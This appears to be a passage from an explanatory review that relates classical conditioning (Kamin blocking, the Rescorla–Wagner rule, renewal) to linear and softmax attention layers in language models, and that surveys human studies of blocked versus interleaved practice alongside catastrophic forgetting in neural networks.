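Here kS is the outcome that the table already predicts from all the cues present, so the bracket contains the prediction error. The learning rate β replaces α times β in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The only other difference between the two equations is that DeltaNet computes a new β for each item. Plain linear attention has no error term, so it learns from pairing alone, as in the account that Kamin's experiments challenged.

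### What the equations imply

Suppose that the cues share no features, the learning rate is 0.3, and each phase has eight trials. DeltaNet then has a blocking index of 0.942, the same as in the earlier calculation for the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In plain linear attention, B and the control cue each gain 1 on each of the eight compound trials, so the index is 0. The index is still 0 if the table fades over time, because B and the control cue fade equally.

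Fading does affect blocking when the layer has an error term. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its whole memory by a number g, between 0 and 1, before each update. The table shows the blocking index that Qiao derived for a constant g after eight A+ trials.

| Kept at each step (g) | 1 AB+ trial | 4 AB+ trials | 8 AB+ trials | 16 AB+ trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
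| 98% | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.783 | 0.666 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.548 | 0.363 | 0.156 |

A predicts almost the whole outcome throughout the compound phase unless its strength fades. With fading, A loses some strength before every trial, which leaves a prediction error that strengthens both A and B. B's strength therefore keeps getting closer to the control cue's as compound trials continue. Extra compound trials did not have this effect in Kamin's rats.

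DeltaNet and another kind of layer behave differently when the phases are reversed. In DeltaNet, as under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, eight A+ trials after eight AB+ trials leave the response to B at 0.5. If the keys for A and B overlap, the A+ trials raise that response, to 0.64 when the overlap is 0.3, whereas backward blocking would lower it.

MesaNet, an attention layer from 2025, instead finds the strengths that best fit all the trials so far, a method called least squares. The A+ trials require A to have a strength of 1, and the AB+ trials require A and B to add up to 1, so B must be 0. In Qiao's simulation, B fell from 0.5 to 0.0001. The method includes a small penalty λ on large strengths (not the λ of the Rescorla–Wagner rule), and after n₁ compound trials and n₂ trials with A alone,

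strength of B = λn₁ ÷ (λ² + λ(2n₁ + n₂) + n₁n₂).

Setting λ to 1 and both numbers of trials to 8 gives 8 ÷ 89, or 0.09. The Kalman filter gave the same figure earlier because it solves the same problem one trial at a time. By this test, MesaNet resembles people in the allergy task more closely than DeltaNet does.

### Networks trained only to recall pairs

The derivations assume cues that share no features. A trained layer computes its own keys, values and learning rates, which could weaken or remove the effect. Qiao therefore trained small networks with one or two attention layers on inputs that never included Kamin's design. Each input contained four to 16 random cue-outcome pairs followed by a cue on its own, and the network had to produce the matching outcome.

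The effect was harder to measure in the networks than in the equations, because the networks learned to produce an output that points in the same direction as the correct outcome, and even a weak association can do that. An index based on direction was only 0.084 for one-layer DeltaNet networks, still well above the 0.002 for plain linear attention.

A *summation test* avoids this problem by presenting B together with a cue for a different outcome. Suppose apples (A) and then apples with beans (B) have led to a rash, while garlic has led to a headache. Beans with garlic should produce a mixture of rash and headache if the network strongly associates beans with the rash, but mainly headache if the apples have blocked the beans. The score is higher when the earlier training with A moves the output further towards the second outcome. Each phase had four trials.

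| Attention layer | Score, one layer | Score, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.259 | 0.253 |
| Plain linear attention | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Linear attention with fading | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Softmax attention | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Each score is an average over three networks. The one-layer networks gave very consistent results, but with two layers, DeltaNet's advantage over plain linear attention could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.43.

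The scores also changed with the number of trials as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts. The one-layer DeltaNet score was 66 percent of its four-trial value after one A+ trial and 90 percent after two. At the networks' average learning rate of 0.68, the rule gives 70 and 91 percent. Extending the compound phase from four trials to seven changed the score only from 0.259 to 0.257. This agreement is better evidence for the correspondence than any single score, because a general tendency to favour early examples would not produce the same pattern.

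### Why the trained effect is weaker than the formula

At the trained networks' learning rates, the formula gives a blocking index of about 0.96. An attention layer has several *heads*, which work in parallel and have their own tables. Qiao measured an average index of 0.47 in the output of the heads, 0.14 in the size of the network's final output, and 0.08 in the direction of that final output.

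Much of the first drop occurs because DeltaNet scales every key to the same length, which keeps the updates stable. This makes the key for AB shorter than the sum of the keys for A and B. If the two cues share no features, each contributes only 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its usual amount. When A alone predicts 0.942 of the outcome, the compound predicts only 0.666, so a third of the outcome is still unexplained and B can gain associative strength. The blocking index falls to 0.666, and a simulation with random cues gave 0.672. Learning about A does not fully carry over to AB, which is the same reason Soto suggested for rats that hear two similar sounds.

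The trained keys also overlapped, with a similarity of about 0.22 (1 means identical), so some of what a head learned about A appeared in its response to B. The control cue gained in the same way from its own first phase, which made the two conditions more alike. When Qiao put the actual keys into the equations step by step, they accounted for nearly all of the drop from 0.96 to 0.47. The rest of the weakening happened after the heads, where the network combines and rescales their outputs.

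Qiao then made the cues more similar, which raised the similarity of their keys to 0.55. The index in the heads fell from 0.47 to 0.28 and the summation score from 0.259 to 0.170, but neither disappeared. The dispute over the failed rat studies lacked this kind of experiment, though Qiao tested a network that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule by design.

### Why softmax attention shows almost none

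Softmax attention computes a weighted average of the stored values:

response = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and examples whose keys match the query more closely get more weight. In Kamin's design, every stored example has the same outcome, so the weighted average is that outcome whatever the weights are. Training on A first therefore makes no difference to the response to B.

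The summation test includes a second outcome, so the weights matter. Beans with garlic resemble the stored examples of apples with beans and of garlic, but the examples of apples alone match no better than those of an unrelated food, so the first phase still has almost no effect. The layer stores the full outcome of each AB+ trial without subtracting what A already predicts.

Stored examples in softmax attention compete for weight when the layer computes a response. This differs from the comparator hypothesis, in which a strong association with A reduces the response to B. The examples compete over which outcome the layer returns, so when they share an outcome, the competition doesn't reduce the response. DeltaNet and softmax attention also differ in overshadowing. In simulations without trained weights, a cue with a third of its partner's salience had 14 percent of the strength in DeltaNet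 that it would have had alone, compared with 100 percent in softmax attention.

This explanation covers a single layer. Other researchers have shown that a stack of softmax layers can learn to perform a form of gradient descent on the examples in its input, which would bring the prediction error back. The two-layer softmax networks showed no sign of this, but they had trained on a task they could solve by looking up the matching pair. A large language model has many more layers and far more varied training.

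### Replacing an old association

An error term also affects what happens when a cue's outcome changes. Qiao paired a cue with one outcome five times and then with another five times. DeltaNet networks kept 6.5 percent of the first association, while plain linear attention kept 69 percent and softmax attention kept 68 percent. DeltaNet therefore overwrites an earlier association, while the other two return a blend of the old and new outcomes.

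*Renewal* is the return of an extinguished response in the setting where the animal first learned it. DeltaNet's equation, like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, cannot produce renewal if later cues share no features with the extinguished one. Softmax attention retains the original examples. Qiao paired a cue with an outcome in one context, presented it without the outcome in a second context, and tested it in the first. After correction for any response to the context itself, softmax networks showed renewal of 39 percent with one layer and 44 percent with two.

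Of the 21 error-correcting networks, 18 showed no renewal, but this is not very informative because the trained one-layer DeltaNet networks hardly extinguished. Eight trials without the outcome removed only 14 percent of their response, and eight unrelated pairs removed 9 percent. A response that has barely declined cannot recover much. The three networks that did show renewal were among those that had extinguished most.

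Rats show both Kamin blocking and renewal. In these experiments, DeltaNet showed blocking and softmax attention showed renewal, so neither kind of layer is a full model of conditioning.

### Pearce–Hall attention

DeltaNet's learning rate does not depend on how surprising a cue's outcomes have been. Qiao added this in a layer called PH-attention, after Pearce and Hall. The layer keeps a running average of the size of the recent errors for each feature of the keys. It then multiplies the learning rate by

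2 ÷ (1 + e^(−(wα + b))),

where α is the average for the features of the present cue, compared with the average over all features, and w and b are numbers that the network learns. If w is positive, the layer learns faster about cues with surprising outcomes, as Pearce and Hall proposed. If w is negative, it learns more slowly about them, which is closer to Mackintosh's theory. If both are 0, the layer is the same as DeltaNet. Unlike the original Pearce–Hall rule, PH-attention keeps the shared prediction error, so it shows Kamin blocking for the same reason as DeltaNet. Its summation score was 0.278.

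With w set by hand to 0.75, the layer learned 1.75 times as fast about a cue whose outcome had varied as about one whose outcome had been constant. DeltaNet learned equally fast about both. One task tested whether this difference improves performance. Half the cues had a new outcome on every trial, while the others had a fixed outcome with random noise added. A network given each cue's type could set its learning rates accordingly, and it scored 0.072 higher than DeltaNet on a scale where 1 is perfect, but PH-attention did no better than DeltaNet.

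Noise also produces large errors, so a cue with a fixed but noisy outcome looked as surprising as one whose outcome had really changed. When Qiao reduced the noise and made the average change more slowly, PH-attention beat DeltaNet in all ten runs, but only by 0.003. On the ordinary recall task, where outcomes do not change, none of the 12 heads learned a positive w. If anything, training moved the layer slightly towards Mackintosh's rule.

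### Large models that mix the layers

Several large language models released in 2025 combine softmax attention layers with linear attention layers. Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses a related layer, Kimi Delta Attention, so both include an error term. MiniMax-01 uses *lightning attention*, which includes fading but no error term. If the equations held in these models, the linear layers in the first two would show Kamin blocking that weakens over a long compound phase, and those in MiniMax-01 would show none.

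Nobody appears to have tested this. Qiao proposed related tests for such models, including one of whether a late correction replaces an earlier association, but ran none at full scale. The softmax layers could supply the answer that a linear layer had blocked. Even in Qiao's small networks, most of the effect in the heads did not reach the output.

Long inputs also cause interference between stored pairs. When plain linear attention stores n pairs with random keys of length d, the average squared error in recalling one outcome is (n − 1)/d, compared with a squared size of 1 for the outcome itself. With 1,000 pairs and keys of length 128, the error is about 7.8, which would hide a small difference between a blocked cue and a control cue. A short input would therefore be a better starting point for an experiment.

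### Association experiments with language models

No published experiment seems to have run Kamin's design in the context of a large language model, though several come close in some respect.

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, studied how six open models with 1 to 9 billion weights learn a pair of tokens (words or word fragments). The input repeated the same two tokens many times and ended with the first, and the model had to predict the second. All six models eventually reached 90 to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy later declined in two of them, after about 40 repetitions in Llama2-7b and 3,000 in Mistral-7b, although the input was still within the model's length limit.

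Kolling and colleagues mainly examined how the model's internal activity for the two tokens changed. Once accuracy had levelled off, tokens that had been moderately similar at the start became less similar, as one theory of human memory predicts. They became even less similar when many other words in the vocabulary could easily replace the second token. This is a kind of competition between possible outcomes, whereas in Kamin's design cues compete to predict one outcome. The experiment had no compounds and no earlier training on one cue. It does show that repetition alone can establish an association in context, which a test of Kamin blocking needs for its A+ phase. But since the input contained only one pair, a model could succeed by continuing an alternating pattern.

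The Rescorla–Wagner rule itself appears in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, where Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question along with a mix of relevant passages and inappropriate ones, such as fake news or hate speech. A small amount of bad material had a disproportionate effect. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23 percent, and further bad passages did progressively less damage.

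To describe this pattern, they let V stand for the probability that the answer draws on a given type of passage, and changed the rule to

ΔV_X = α_X β(λ − V_X − γ × the sum of the other strengths).

With γ at 1, this is the usual rule, but the bracket would always be zero and nothing could change, because Wang and colleagues also set λ to 1 and assumed that the probabilities add up to 1. With a smaller γ, the bracket becomes (1 − γ)(1 − V_X), which depends only on the type's own share. This removes the shared error that produces Kamin blocking and leaves a rule more like the older formulas of Hull and of Bush and Mosteller. The types of passage compete only because the model rescales their shares to add up to 1 after each step.

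The experiment could not have revealed Kamin blocking, so the strong influence of a single false passage is not evidence that language models lack it. Wang and colleagues rotated the passages through every position to average out the effects of order, while Kamin's design depends on A coming first. A false passage also supports a different answer, so it is not redundant in the way Kamin's light was.

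The procedure in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) is closer to the allergy task. The models read a series of trials, each stating whether a possible cause and an outcome had occurred, and then rated the cause's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Blocking could not occur because there was only one possible cause, but an experimenter could easily add a second.

Other experiments use two causes but involve no learning. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared people with four language models on problems where either of two causes can produce an effect. When a problem stated that the effect and one cause were present, GPT-4o and Claude rated the other cause as less likely, a pattern called explaining away. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not. Backward blocking has a similar logic, but it concerns whether something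 is a cause at all, while explaining away concerns whether a known cause is present on one occasion. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) uses the same kind of problem, and its prompts state which causes produce the effect, so the models don't need to learn this from trials.

*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) has a section on classical conditioning, but it doesn't test competition between cues. It measures whether a model avoids a tool, file type or directory that has caused failures, and the examples involve one warning sign at a time. A version of Kamin's design would pair a new sign with one that already predicted failure, then test whether the model avoided the new sign when it appeared alone.

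Testing a language model directly on the allergy task would not be difficult. The experimenter could describe meals of invented foods in the input, include the unrelated-cue comparison that Maes and colleagues prefer, and record the probability the model assigns to a reaction to the added food. Varying the order of the meals would also be important, because the order of examples can affect what language models learn from context, as *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports for blocked practice.

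A low probability for the added food could still have two explanations. The layers might be correcting errors, or the model might have learned from text about causes to reason that a food which adds nothing to a reaction is harmless. The manipulation that Beckers and colleagues used with people would help distinguish the two. If Kamin blocking weakened when the input described every reaction as the strongest possible, reasoning would be the better explanation, because DeltaNet's equation has no term for how strong an outcome could have been.

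## Blocked and interleaved practice in people

The blocking advantage, unlike Kamin blocking, concerns whether people learn better when they finish one kind of trial before starting the next (a blocked schedule) than when the kinds are mixed (an interleaved schedule). Either schedule could plausibly work better. Someone learning to recognise trees on an interleaved schedule may see an oak straight after a maple, which shows how they differ. When another maple appears, the learner also has to recall the earlier ones. On a blocked schedule, a run of maples shows what maples have in common. A learner who suspects that maples have lobed leaves can check this on the next tree without keeping another category in mind.

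### Learning painters' styles

In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) expected students to learn better from the blocked schedule. They showed 120 students six landscapes by each of 12 mostly little-known painters, with the painter's name under each painting. Each student saw half the painters' work on a blocked schedule and half on an interleaved one, then tried to name the painters of new landscapes.

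In the first round of the test, students named the right artist for 61 percent of paintings by the interleaved painters and 35 percent of those by the blocked painters. When 72 other students each followed only one schedule, the figures were 59 and 36 percent.

The students might have learned the blocked styles equally well but forgotten the painters' names. Another experiment tested this with 80 students, who only had to say whether a new painting was by any painter they had studied. They recognised 77 percent of paintings by interleaved painters and 67 percent of those by blocked painters, with similar false-alarm rates. The advantage of interleaving was smaller (d = 0.41, compared with 0.99 in the first experiment), so memory for names may explain some of the original difference, but not all of it.

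Most students did not notice that interleaving had helped them. In the first experiment, 78 percent did better with the interleaved painters, yet 78 percent said afterwards that the blocked schedule had been at least as good. Kornell and Bjork suspected that consecutive paintings by one artist are easy to take in, and that people mistake this ease for learning.

An interleaved schedule also puts more time between two paintings by the same artist, which could itself help, but the contrast between neighbouring paintings seems to matter more. *Why interleaving enhances inductive learning* (Birnbaum, Kornell and colleagues, 2013) reports that Kang and Pashler found no improvement in learning when they added gaps without mixing the categories.

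### Similarity within and between categories

*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined 238 comparisons of the two schedules from 59 studies with 8,466 participants. The average advantage of interleaving was 0.42 standard deviations, but the effect depended heavily on the material.

| Material | Interleaving advantage |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical problems | 0.34 |
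| Words | −0.39 |

The negative figure for words is a blocking advantage. A standard correction for journals' preference for successful experiments lowered the overall average to 0.29, although differences between materials can distort this correction. In experiments that varied the timing, the interleaving advantage was 0.73 when items followed each other immediately, but 0.22 and not statistically significant when gaps of 10 or 30 seconds separated them. This supports the idea that people learn by comparing neighbouring items.

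Carvalho and Goldstone, in *What you learn is more than what you see*, offer a theory that could explain the advantages of both interleaving and blocking. People notice how successive items differ when practice is interleaved, and what the items share when it is blocked. Interleaving should therefore help when the categories look alike, and blocking should help when members of the same category look so different that their common feature is hard to find.

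To test this, Brunmair and Richter asked five people to rate how similar the items in each study were. The interleaving advantage was larger when different categories resembled each other, as the theory predicts, but also when members of the same category differed more, which is the opposite of its prediction. Brunmair and Richter still counted both results as support. The second result weakened once they accounted for the type of material, so it may partly reflect other differences between the studies.

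The result for words fits the theory better. In one experiment, people learned concepts such as "is loud" or "can fly" from words such as *eagle*, *rose* and *cave*. Two words for things that fly may have little else in common. People learned these concepts better on a blocked schedule.

### Rules that people can put into words

Russin and colleagues instead propose that people learn better with blocked practice when a simple rule governs the task, and with interleaved practice when no such rule exists. A 1956 experiment by Kurtz and Hovland, which Kornell and Bjork describe, fits this account. People learned four categories of simple drawings and did better on a blocked schedule. One category, the "Kem", was any drawing with a circle near the top.

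The most direct evidence comes from Noh, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal sequencing during category learning*. They told 132 people that four robots had each drawn a set of lines, and asked them to learn each robot's way of drawing. The 64 lines varied in length, slope and position on the screen, but position was irrelevant. For half of the people, a short rule described each robot's lines, such as "short and steep". For the others, Noh and colleagues rotated the boundaries between the categories by 45 degrees, so that length and slope still determined which robot had drawn a line, but no short rule described each robot's lines.

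Both versions therefore required people to use two features, but only one had a rule that people could put into words. Rotation also leaves the distances between the items unchanged, so Carvalho and Goldstone's theory gives no obvious reason for the best schedule to differ between the versions.

Everyone saw each line once, with the robot's label, for 3.5 seconds. The blocked group saw all 16 lines by one robot before going on to the next, and the interleaved group saw all 64 in random order. Both groups then sorted the lines without feedback. A second experiment with 192 people added an ellipse of varying length, which was also irrelevant. Guessing would give 25 percent correct.

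| Experiment | Rule | Blocked | Interleaved | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy to state | 55% | 46% | 0.47 | 0.055 |
| 1 | Hard to state | 55% | 61% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Easy to state | 44% | 38% | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Hard to state | 42% | 47% | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Only one of the four differences is statistically significant by itself. The evidence that the best schedule depends on the rule is stronger (p = 0.022 in the first experiment and 0.01 in the second). Noh and colleagues pooled their data, including a small pilot study, and found an advantage of 7 percentage points for blocking with easily stated rules and 5 points for interleaving with the other categories.

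Noh and colleagues explained the results with a theory that people have two learning systems. One tests explicit rules and depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The other gradually links what a person sees to a response, without a rule the person could describe. An interleaved schedule makes people work on four rules at once, which overloads the first system. When no usable rule exists, this overload may help by making people stop looking for one sooner.

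To check this, they worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. In the first experiment's rule condition, 21 of 36 people on the blocked schedule seemed to use a rule combining length and slope, compared with 15 of 32 on the interleaved schedule. This difference is consistent with the explanation but far too small to establish it.

Another possible explanation is that a blocked schedule helps people discover which features to ignore, something they can do without seeing one category at a time. In the pilot study, some people saw the four categories mixed together, but with the irrelevant features grouped so that they changed less often. They did about as well as the blocked group.

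Noh and colleagues warned that a blocked schedule may not always be best for learning rules. They thought interleaving might be better when the rules are very simple or there are only one or two categories. Russin and colleagues gave networks a two-category task with a rule about a single feature, so their task does not closely match the human experiment.

### Coloured animals on a grid

A blocked schedule can also help people apply what they have learned to new combinations. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022), people saw a coloured shape, such as a red crab, and moved a pirate to where they expected to find treasure. In the grid version, one feature determined how far left or right the treasure was, and the other determined how high it was. With five colours and five shapes, there were 25 pictures and 25 places.

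In each of 14 rounds, people received feedback on nine pictures, which showed one shape in every colour and one colour on every shape. They then placed the other 16 pictures without feedback. Someone who had worked out what colour meant and what shape meant could place all 16 correctly.

The blocked group saw one feature change while the other stayed the same, and then the reverse. The interleaved group saw the same nine pictures in random order. Dekker and colleagues counted people as generalizing if their answers for the 16 untaught pictures in the last seven rounds fitted the correct places better than random guesses would.

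On the grid, 47 of 58 people generalized after blocked trials and 36 of 60 after interleaved ones. In another version, one feature determined the distance from the centre and the other determined the direction. In that version, 57 of 62 people generalized after blocked trials and 48 of 60 after interleaved ones, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). A finer measure of how closely people's answers matched the correct places showed a significant advantage for blocked trials in both versions.

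Dekker and colleagues think that changing one feature at a time makes its effect easier to see. Many people seemed to learn the features separately. For 277 of 478 people, the answers were best explained by a stage in which they knew what one feature meant but not the other. The same was true for 75 of 478 simulated learners that never went through such a stage. However, this stage was not detectably more common on the blocked schedule, so it cannot by itself explain the advantage.

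### Stories in a café and a brew house

*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (Beukers, Collin and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest blocking advantage among these experiments. A *schema* is a person's knowledge of how a certain kind of event usually unfolds, such as ordering in a restaurant. People read 200 short stories, each set in either the Deep Ocean Cafe or the Jungle Brew House, and repeatedly chose which of two events would come next. The same events occurred in both places, but what followed them was reversed, so if waiting patiently in line led to one event in the cafe, it led to the other in the brew house. Nobody told the readers that the location mattered.

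One group read the first 160 stories in blocks of 40, alternating between the two places, while for another group the place changed after every story. Both groups then read 40 stories in random order. On these, the blocked group predicted 88 percent of events correctly and the interleaved group 59 percent (d = 1.81; guessing would give 50 percent). In a repeat of the experiment, the groups scored 90 and 65 percent.

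These figures leave out people who failed attention checks, who made up more than half of the second sample. With everyone included, the effects shrink to 1.15 and 0.74 standard deviations, which are still large. Beukers and colleagues also told an interleaved group to attend to the location and repeated it in bold in every sentence. That group reached only 68 percent, so simply overlooking the location doesn't explain the poor results.

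Their explanation is based on prediction error. After 40 stories in the café, a reader has firm expectations, and the first brew house stories violate them. The surprise leads the reader to start a separate schema instead of revising the old one. A reader who switches places after every story never forms such firm expectations and may merge the two places into one confusing schema. In this account, unlike in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the error also determines which memory the learner changes.

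This account led to a new prediction that blocks should help more at the start of training than later, when a merged schema has already formed. Beukers and colleagues tested it by giving each group 80 blocked and 80 interleaved stories and varying when the blocks came. People whose blocks came first did better in the final part than those whose blocks came in the middle (d = 1.04) or at the end (d = 0.76), and a second sample gave the same result. The group with blocks at the end had the most recent blocked practice, so recency cannot explain the pattern.

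The mathematical model behind the explanation is less secure, because it fitted the results only after Beukers and colleagues assumed that readers ignore the one unpredictable step in each story. They also designed the two schemas to be as easy to confuse as possible, and they point out that people may not need to form separate schemas when the events themselves differ.

### A lead that can disappear

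Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, taught people three tasks that used the same pictures of insects. The insects differed in their legs, antennae and mouthparts, and each task required a different judgement about them. The design is similar to the tree-planting task of Flesch and colleagues, in which people also did better after blocked training.

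In one experiment, 89 people saw a planet before each insect appeared, and the planet's colour indicated which task to do. Late in training, the blocked group was right 80 percent of the time and the interleaved group 67 percent. In a test with the tasks mixed and no feedback, the blocked group fell to 75 percent and the interleaved group rose to 73 percent, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Much of the blocked group's original lead may have come from not having to switch tasks.

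In another experiment, 103 people saw the insect first and then labels that named the task, such as "Cold" and "Warm". This time the blocked group stayed ahead in the test and a day later. Habibi and colleagues had changed both the order of presentation and the meaning of the labels, so it is unclear which change made the lead last. Neither group's accuracy improved overnight in either experiment, although the researchers had expected sleep to help the interleaved groups in particular.

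### Cases that do not fit the rule account

Mathematics is the clearest evidence against the claim that rules favour a blocked schedule. Each kind of problem has an explicit rule, such as the formula for the volume of a solid, yet Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving worked better on average. One likely reason is that students often already have the formula and need to learn when to use it. On a blocked schedule, they can apply the same formula every time without identifying the kind of problem.

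The other half of the claim, that interleaving works better when there is no simple rule, also has exceptions. *Evidence that anterograde learning interference depends on the stage of learning* reports an experiment on locating sounds, a skill that people can hardly put into words. The two cues to a sound's position were differences between the ears in timing and in loudness. Listeners who practised only with loudness improved by 1.26 decibels from one day to the next. Those who first completed 300 trials with timing did not improve with loudness (0.01 decibels), but those who switched between the tasks every 60 trials improved by 1.43 decibels. This result fits the claim, but the same paper describes an exception, a 2010 experiment by Banai and colleagues with two tasks of judging short time intervals. People learned both tasks on a blocked schedule and neither when they alternated.

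The meaning of "interleaved" also differs across these experiments. The listeners' runs of 60 trials were longer than the blocks of 40 stories that Beukers and colleagues used, and much longer than the runs of four or five pictures in the treasure task. Carvalho and Goldstone describe blocked and interleaved schedules as two ends of a continuum of how often the categories alternate. A result found at one rate of alternation may not hold at another.

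Blocked practice does not always help people generalize beyond what they have seen. In *Interleaving facilitates the rapid formation of distributed representations*, Zhou, Tandoc and colleagues asked people to infer links between items from statistical regularities. People could do so usefully only after interleaved exposure.

The better schedule may be easier to predict from what the learner still has to work out than from whether a rule exists. Blocking seems to help people discover an unknown rule among distracting features or keep two conflicting patterns apart, while mixing seems to help them distinguish similar things or choose between rules they already know. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* makes a related argument, that the best order depends on the learner's strategy. The explanation above came after most of the results, so it needs its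 own test. One test would be to repeat the experiment with the robots' lines but tell people the rules beforehand. If the blocking advantage comes from discovering the rules, it should disappear.

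## Why standard networks learn better from mixed trials

People often do better after blocked practice when they have to discover a rule or keep two patterns apart. An ordinary neural network usually does worse on the same schedule because of catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989 as catastrophic interference.

### Forgetting with two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, it learns by the delta rule, and both weights start at 0. In task 1 the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 1. In task 2 the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is −1.

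1. Training on task 1 raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1. It stops at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.5, where the error is 0.
2. Training on task 2 changes only w₁, because the second input is 0. The output starts at 0.5, so w₁ falls until it reaches −1.
3. On task 1 the network now gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The error is 1.5, whereas before any training it was only 1.

Yet one pair of weights, w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2, solves both tasks, and mixed trials lead the network to it. As long as the network makes an error on task 1, trials of that task change both weights. Trials of task 2 then push w₁ back towards −1 but can't affect w₂. The weights therefore settle only when w₂ is large enough to remove the error on task 1.

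The second input is 1 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, so it identifies the task. It never changes during a block of task 1, so training does not strengthen its weight more than the first input's. Alternating between complete blocks of the two tasks would reduce the error on task 1, from 1.5 after the first cycle to 0.75 after the second and 0.375 after the third.

Mixing cannot help if the tasks require different answers to the same input. Suppose the input is (1, 1) in both tasks and the correct outputs are 1 and −1. After blocked training, the network gives the answer it learned last. After mixed training, it outputs a value near 0, which is wrong for both tasks.

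### Planting trees in two gardens

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, an early direct comparison, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave people and networks the same two tasks on the same schedules. In this original tree-planting experiment, the volunteers had to work out from the points each tree earned that only leafiness mattered in one garden and only branch density in the other.

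Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. One group finished the first garden before starting the second. In the other groups, the garden changed every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. Everyone then judged 200 new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

The group with a single change of garden did best, beating the random group by 0.47 standard deviations and the group that changed every two trials by 0.80. This is surprising because the random group had practised under the test conditions. Even on test trials straight after a change of garden, the blocked group did better than the random group (d = 0.43).

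One weakness is that the analysis excluded anyone who scored 55 percent or less on the test, leaving 583 of 768 people across all the experiments. If one schedule made more people fail completely, excluding them would understate how much that schedule hurt learning.

The networks showed the opposite pattern. Each was a convolutional network, a standard type for images, trained on pictures of trees in the gardens for 10,000 trials per garden. After mixed training, the networks performed almost perfectly in both gardens. After blocked training, they performed almost perfectly in the second garden but at chance in the first. Their early layers still represented how similar the pictures looked, but their later layers sorted the trees by the second garden's rule even when the picture showed the first garden.

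### How people kept the gardens apart

A volunteer could learn a separate boundary between good and bad trees for each garden, or use one diagonal boundary for both and accept any tree with enough leaves and branches combined. The diagonal is a tempting shortcut because it usually works. With five levels of each feature, of every ten trees that have a right answer, it classifies seven correctly and one incorrectly, and gives no answer for the other two.

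Flesch and colleagues fitted both strategies to each person's choices. They also tested a harder version in which the reward in each garden depended on a combination of leafiness and branch density, so that the rule was hard to put into words. The table shows the estimated probability that separate boundaries were the more common strategy in each group.

| What determined the reward | One change of garden | Random order |
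|---|---|---|
| One feature per garden | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| A combination of features | 0.59 | 0.17 |

Blocked practice helped people separate the gardens in both versions, but it improved test scores only in the first. In the harder version, the four groups scored about the same (p = 0.86) because the blocked group had more accurate boundaries but also made more random errors. The source of those errors is unclear. Judging by test scores alone, blocked practice would seem to help only when people can state the rule.

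In a further experiment, volunteers arranged trees on a screen by similarity before training. When each garden used one feature, blocked practice most helped the people who had arranged the trees by leafiness and branch density.

Flesch and colleagues tried to give their networks the same head start. They first trained another network to compress pictures of trees into the activity of two units and then reconstruct the pictures. The two units came to represent leafiness and branch density. The planting networks forgot less of the first garden after blocked training when they used this network as a fixed first stage, but still forgot much of it.

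The problem occurs with stories as well as pictures. In simulations of the café and brew house stories, Beukers and colleagues found that models that did not split the two places into separate memories showed interference after blocked training.

### A network that does better after blocks

In 2023 Flesch and colleagues published a model that shows the human pattern. It simplifies the trees to blurred spots. A spot's horizontal position matters in one task and its vertical position in the other. Two extra inputs signal the current task. Each of the 100 hidden units outputs zero when its total input is negative.

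An ordinary network of this kind solves both tasks after mixed training, partly because some of its hidden units specialize in one task. About 20 percent of the hidden units came to respond to the relevant feature in one task and were inactive in the other. No such units appeared after blocked training, because a network can solve each task within its block without using the task signal.

The first addition to the model creates this division during blocked training. A hidden unit is silent in task 2 only if its connection from the task 2 signal is negative. A silent unit contributes nothing to the output, so training on task 2 does not change the weights the unit uses for task 1. When the researchers set such connections by hand, the network stopped forgetting.

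To let the network learn the connections, they added a *Hebbian* step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. After each ordinary weight change, the connections from the task signals also change by

Δw = ηy(x − wy),

where x is a task signal, w is its connection to a hidden unit, and y is the unit's total input. The term wy keeps the connections from growing without limit. Suppose the signal for the current task is 0.5 and the signal for the other task is −0.5. If a unit is active in task 1, y is positive, so its connection from the task 1 signal rises and the other falls. In task 2 both signals change sign. If the connections have made y negative by then, the products of x and y keep their signs, and the connections continue to move apart. With this step, networks trained in blocks still performed task 1 perfectly after learning task 2.

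That removes the cost of blocks but doesn't make mixed training any worse. The second addition does this by letting the task signal carry over between trials:

signal used = (1 − α) × current signal + α × signal used on the previous trial.

If α is 0.8, 80 percent of the signal on the first trial after a long block still comes from the old task. By the tenth trial, that share has dropped to 11 percent. This carryover hardly matters in a block of 200 trials, but it affects nearly every trial when the order is random. As α increased, networks trained on mixed trials moved from two boundaries to the single diagonal one.

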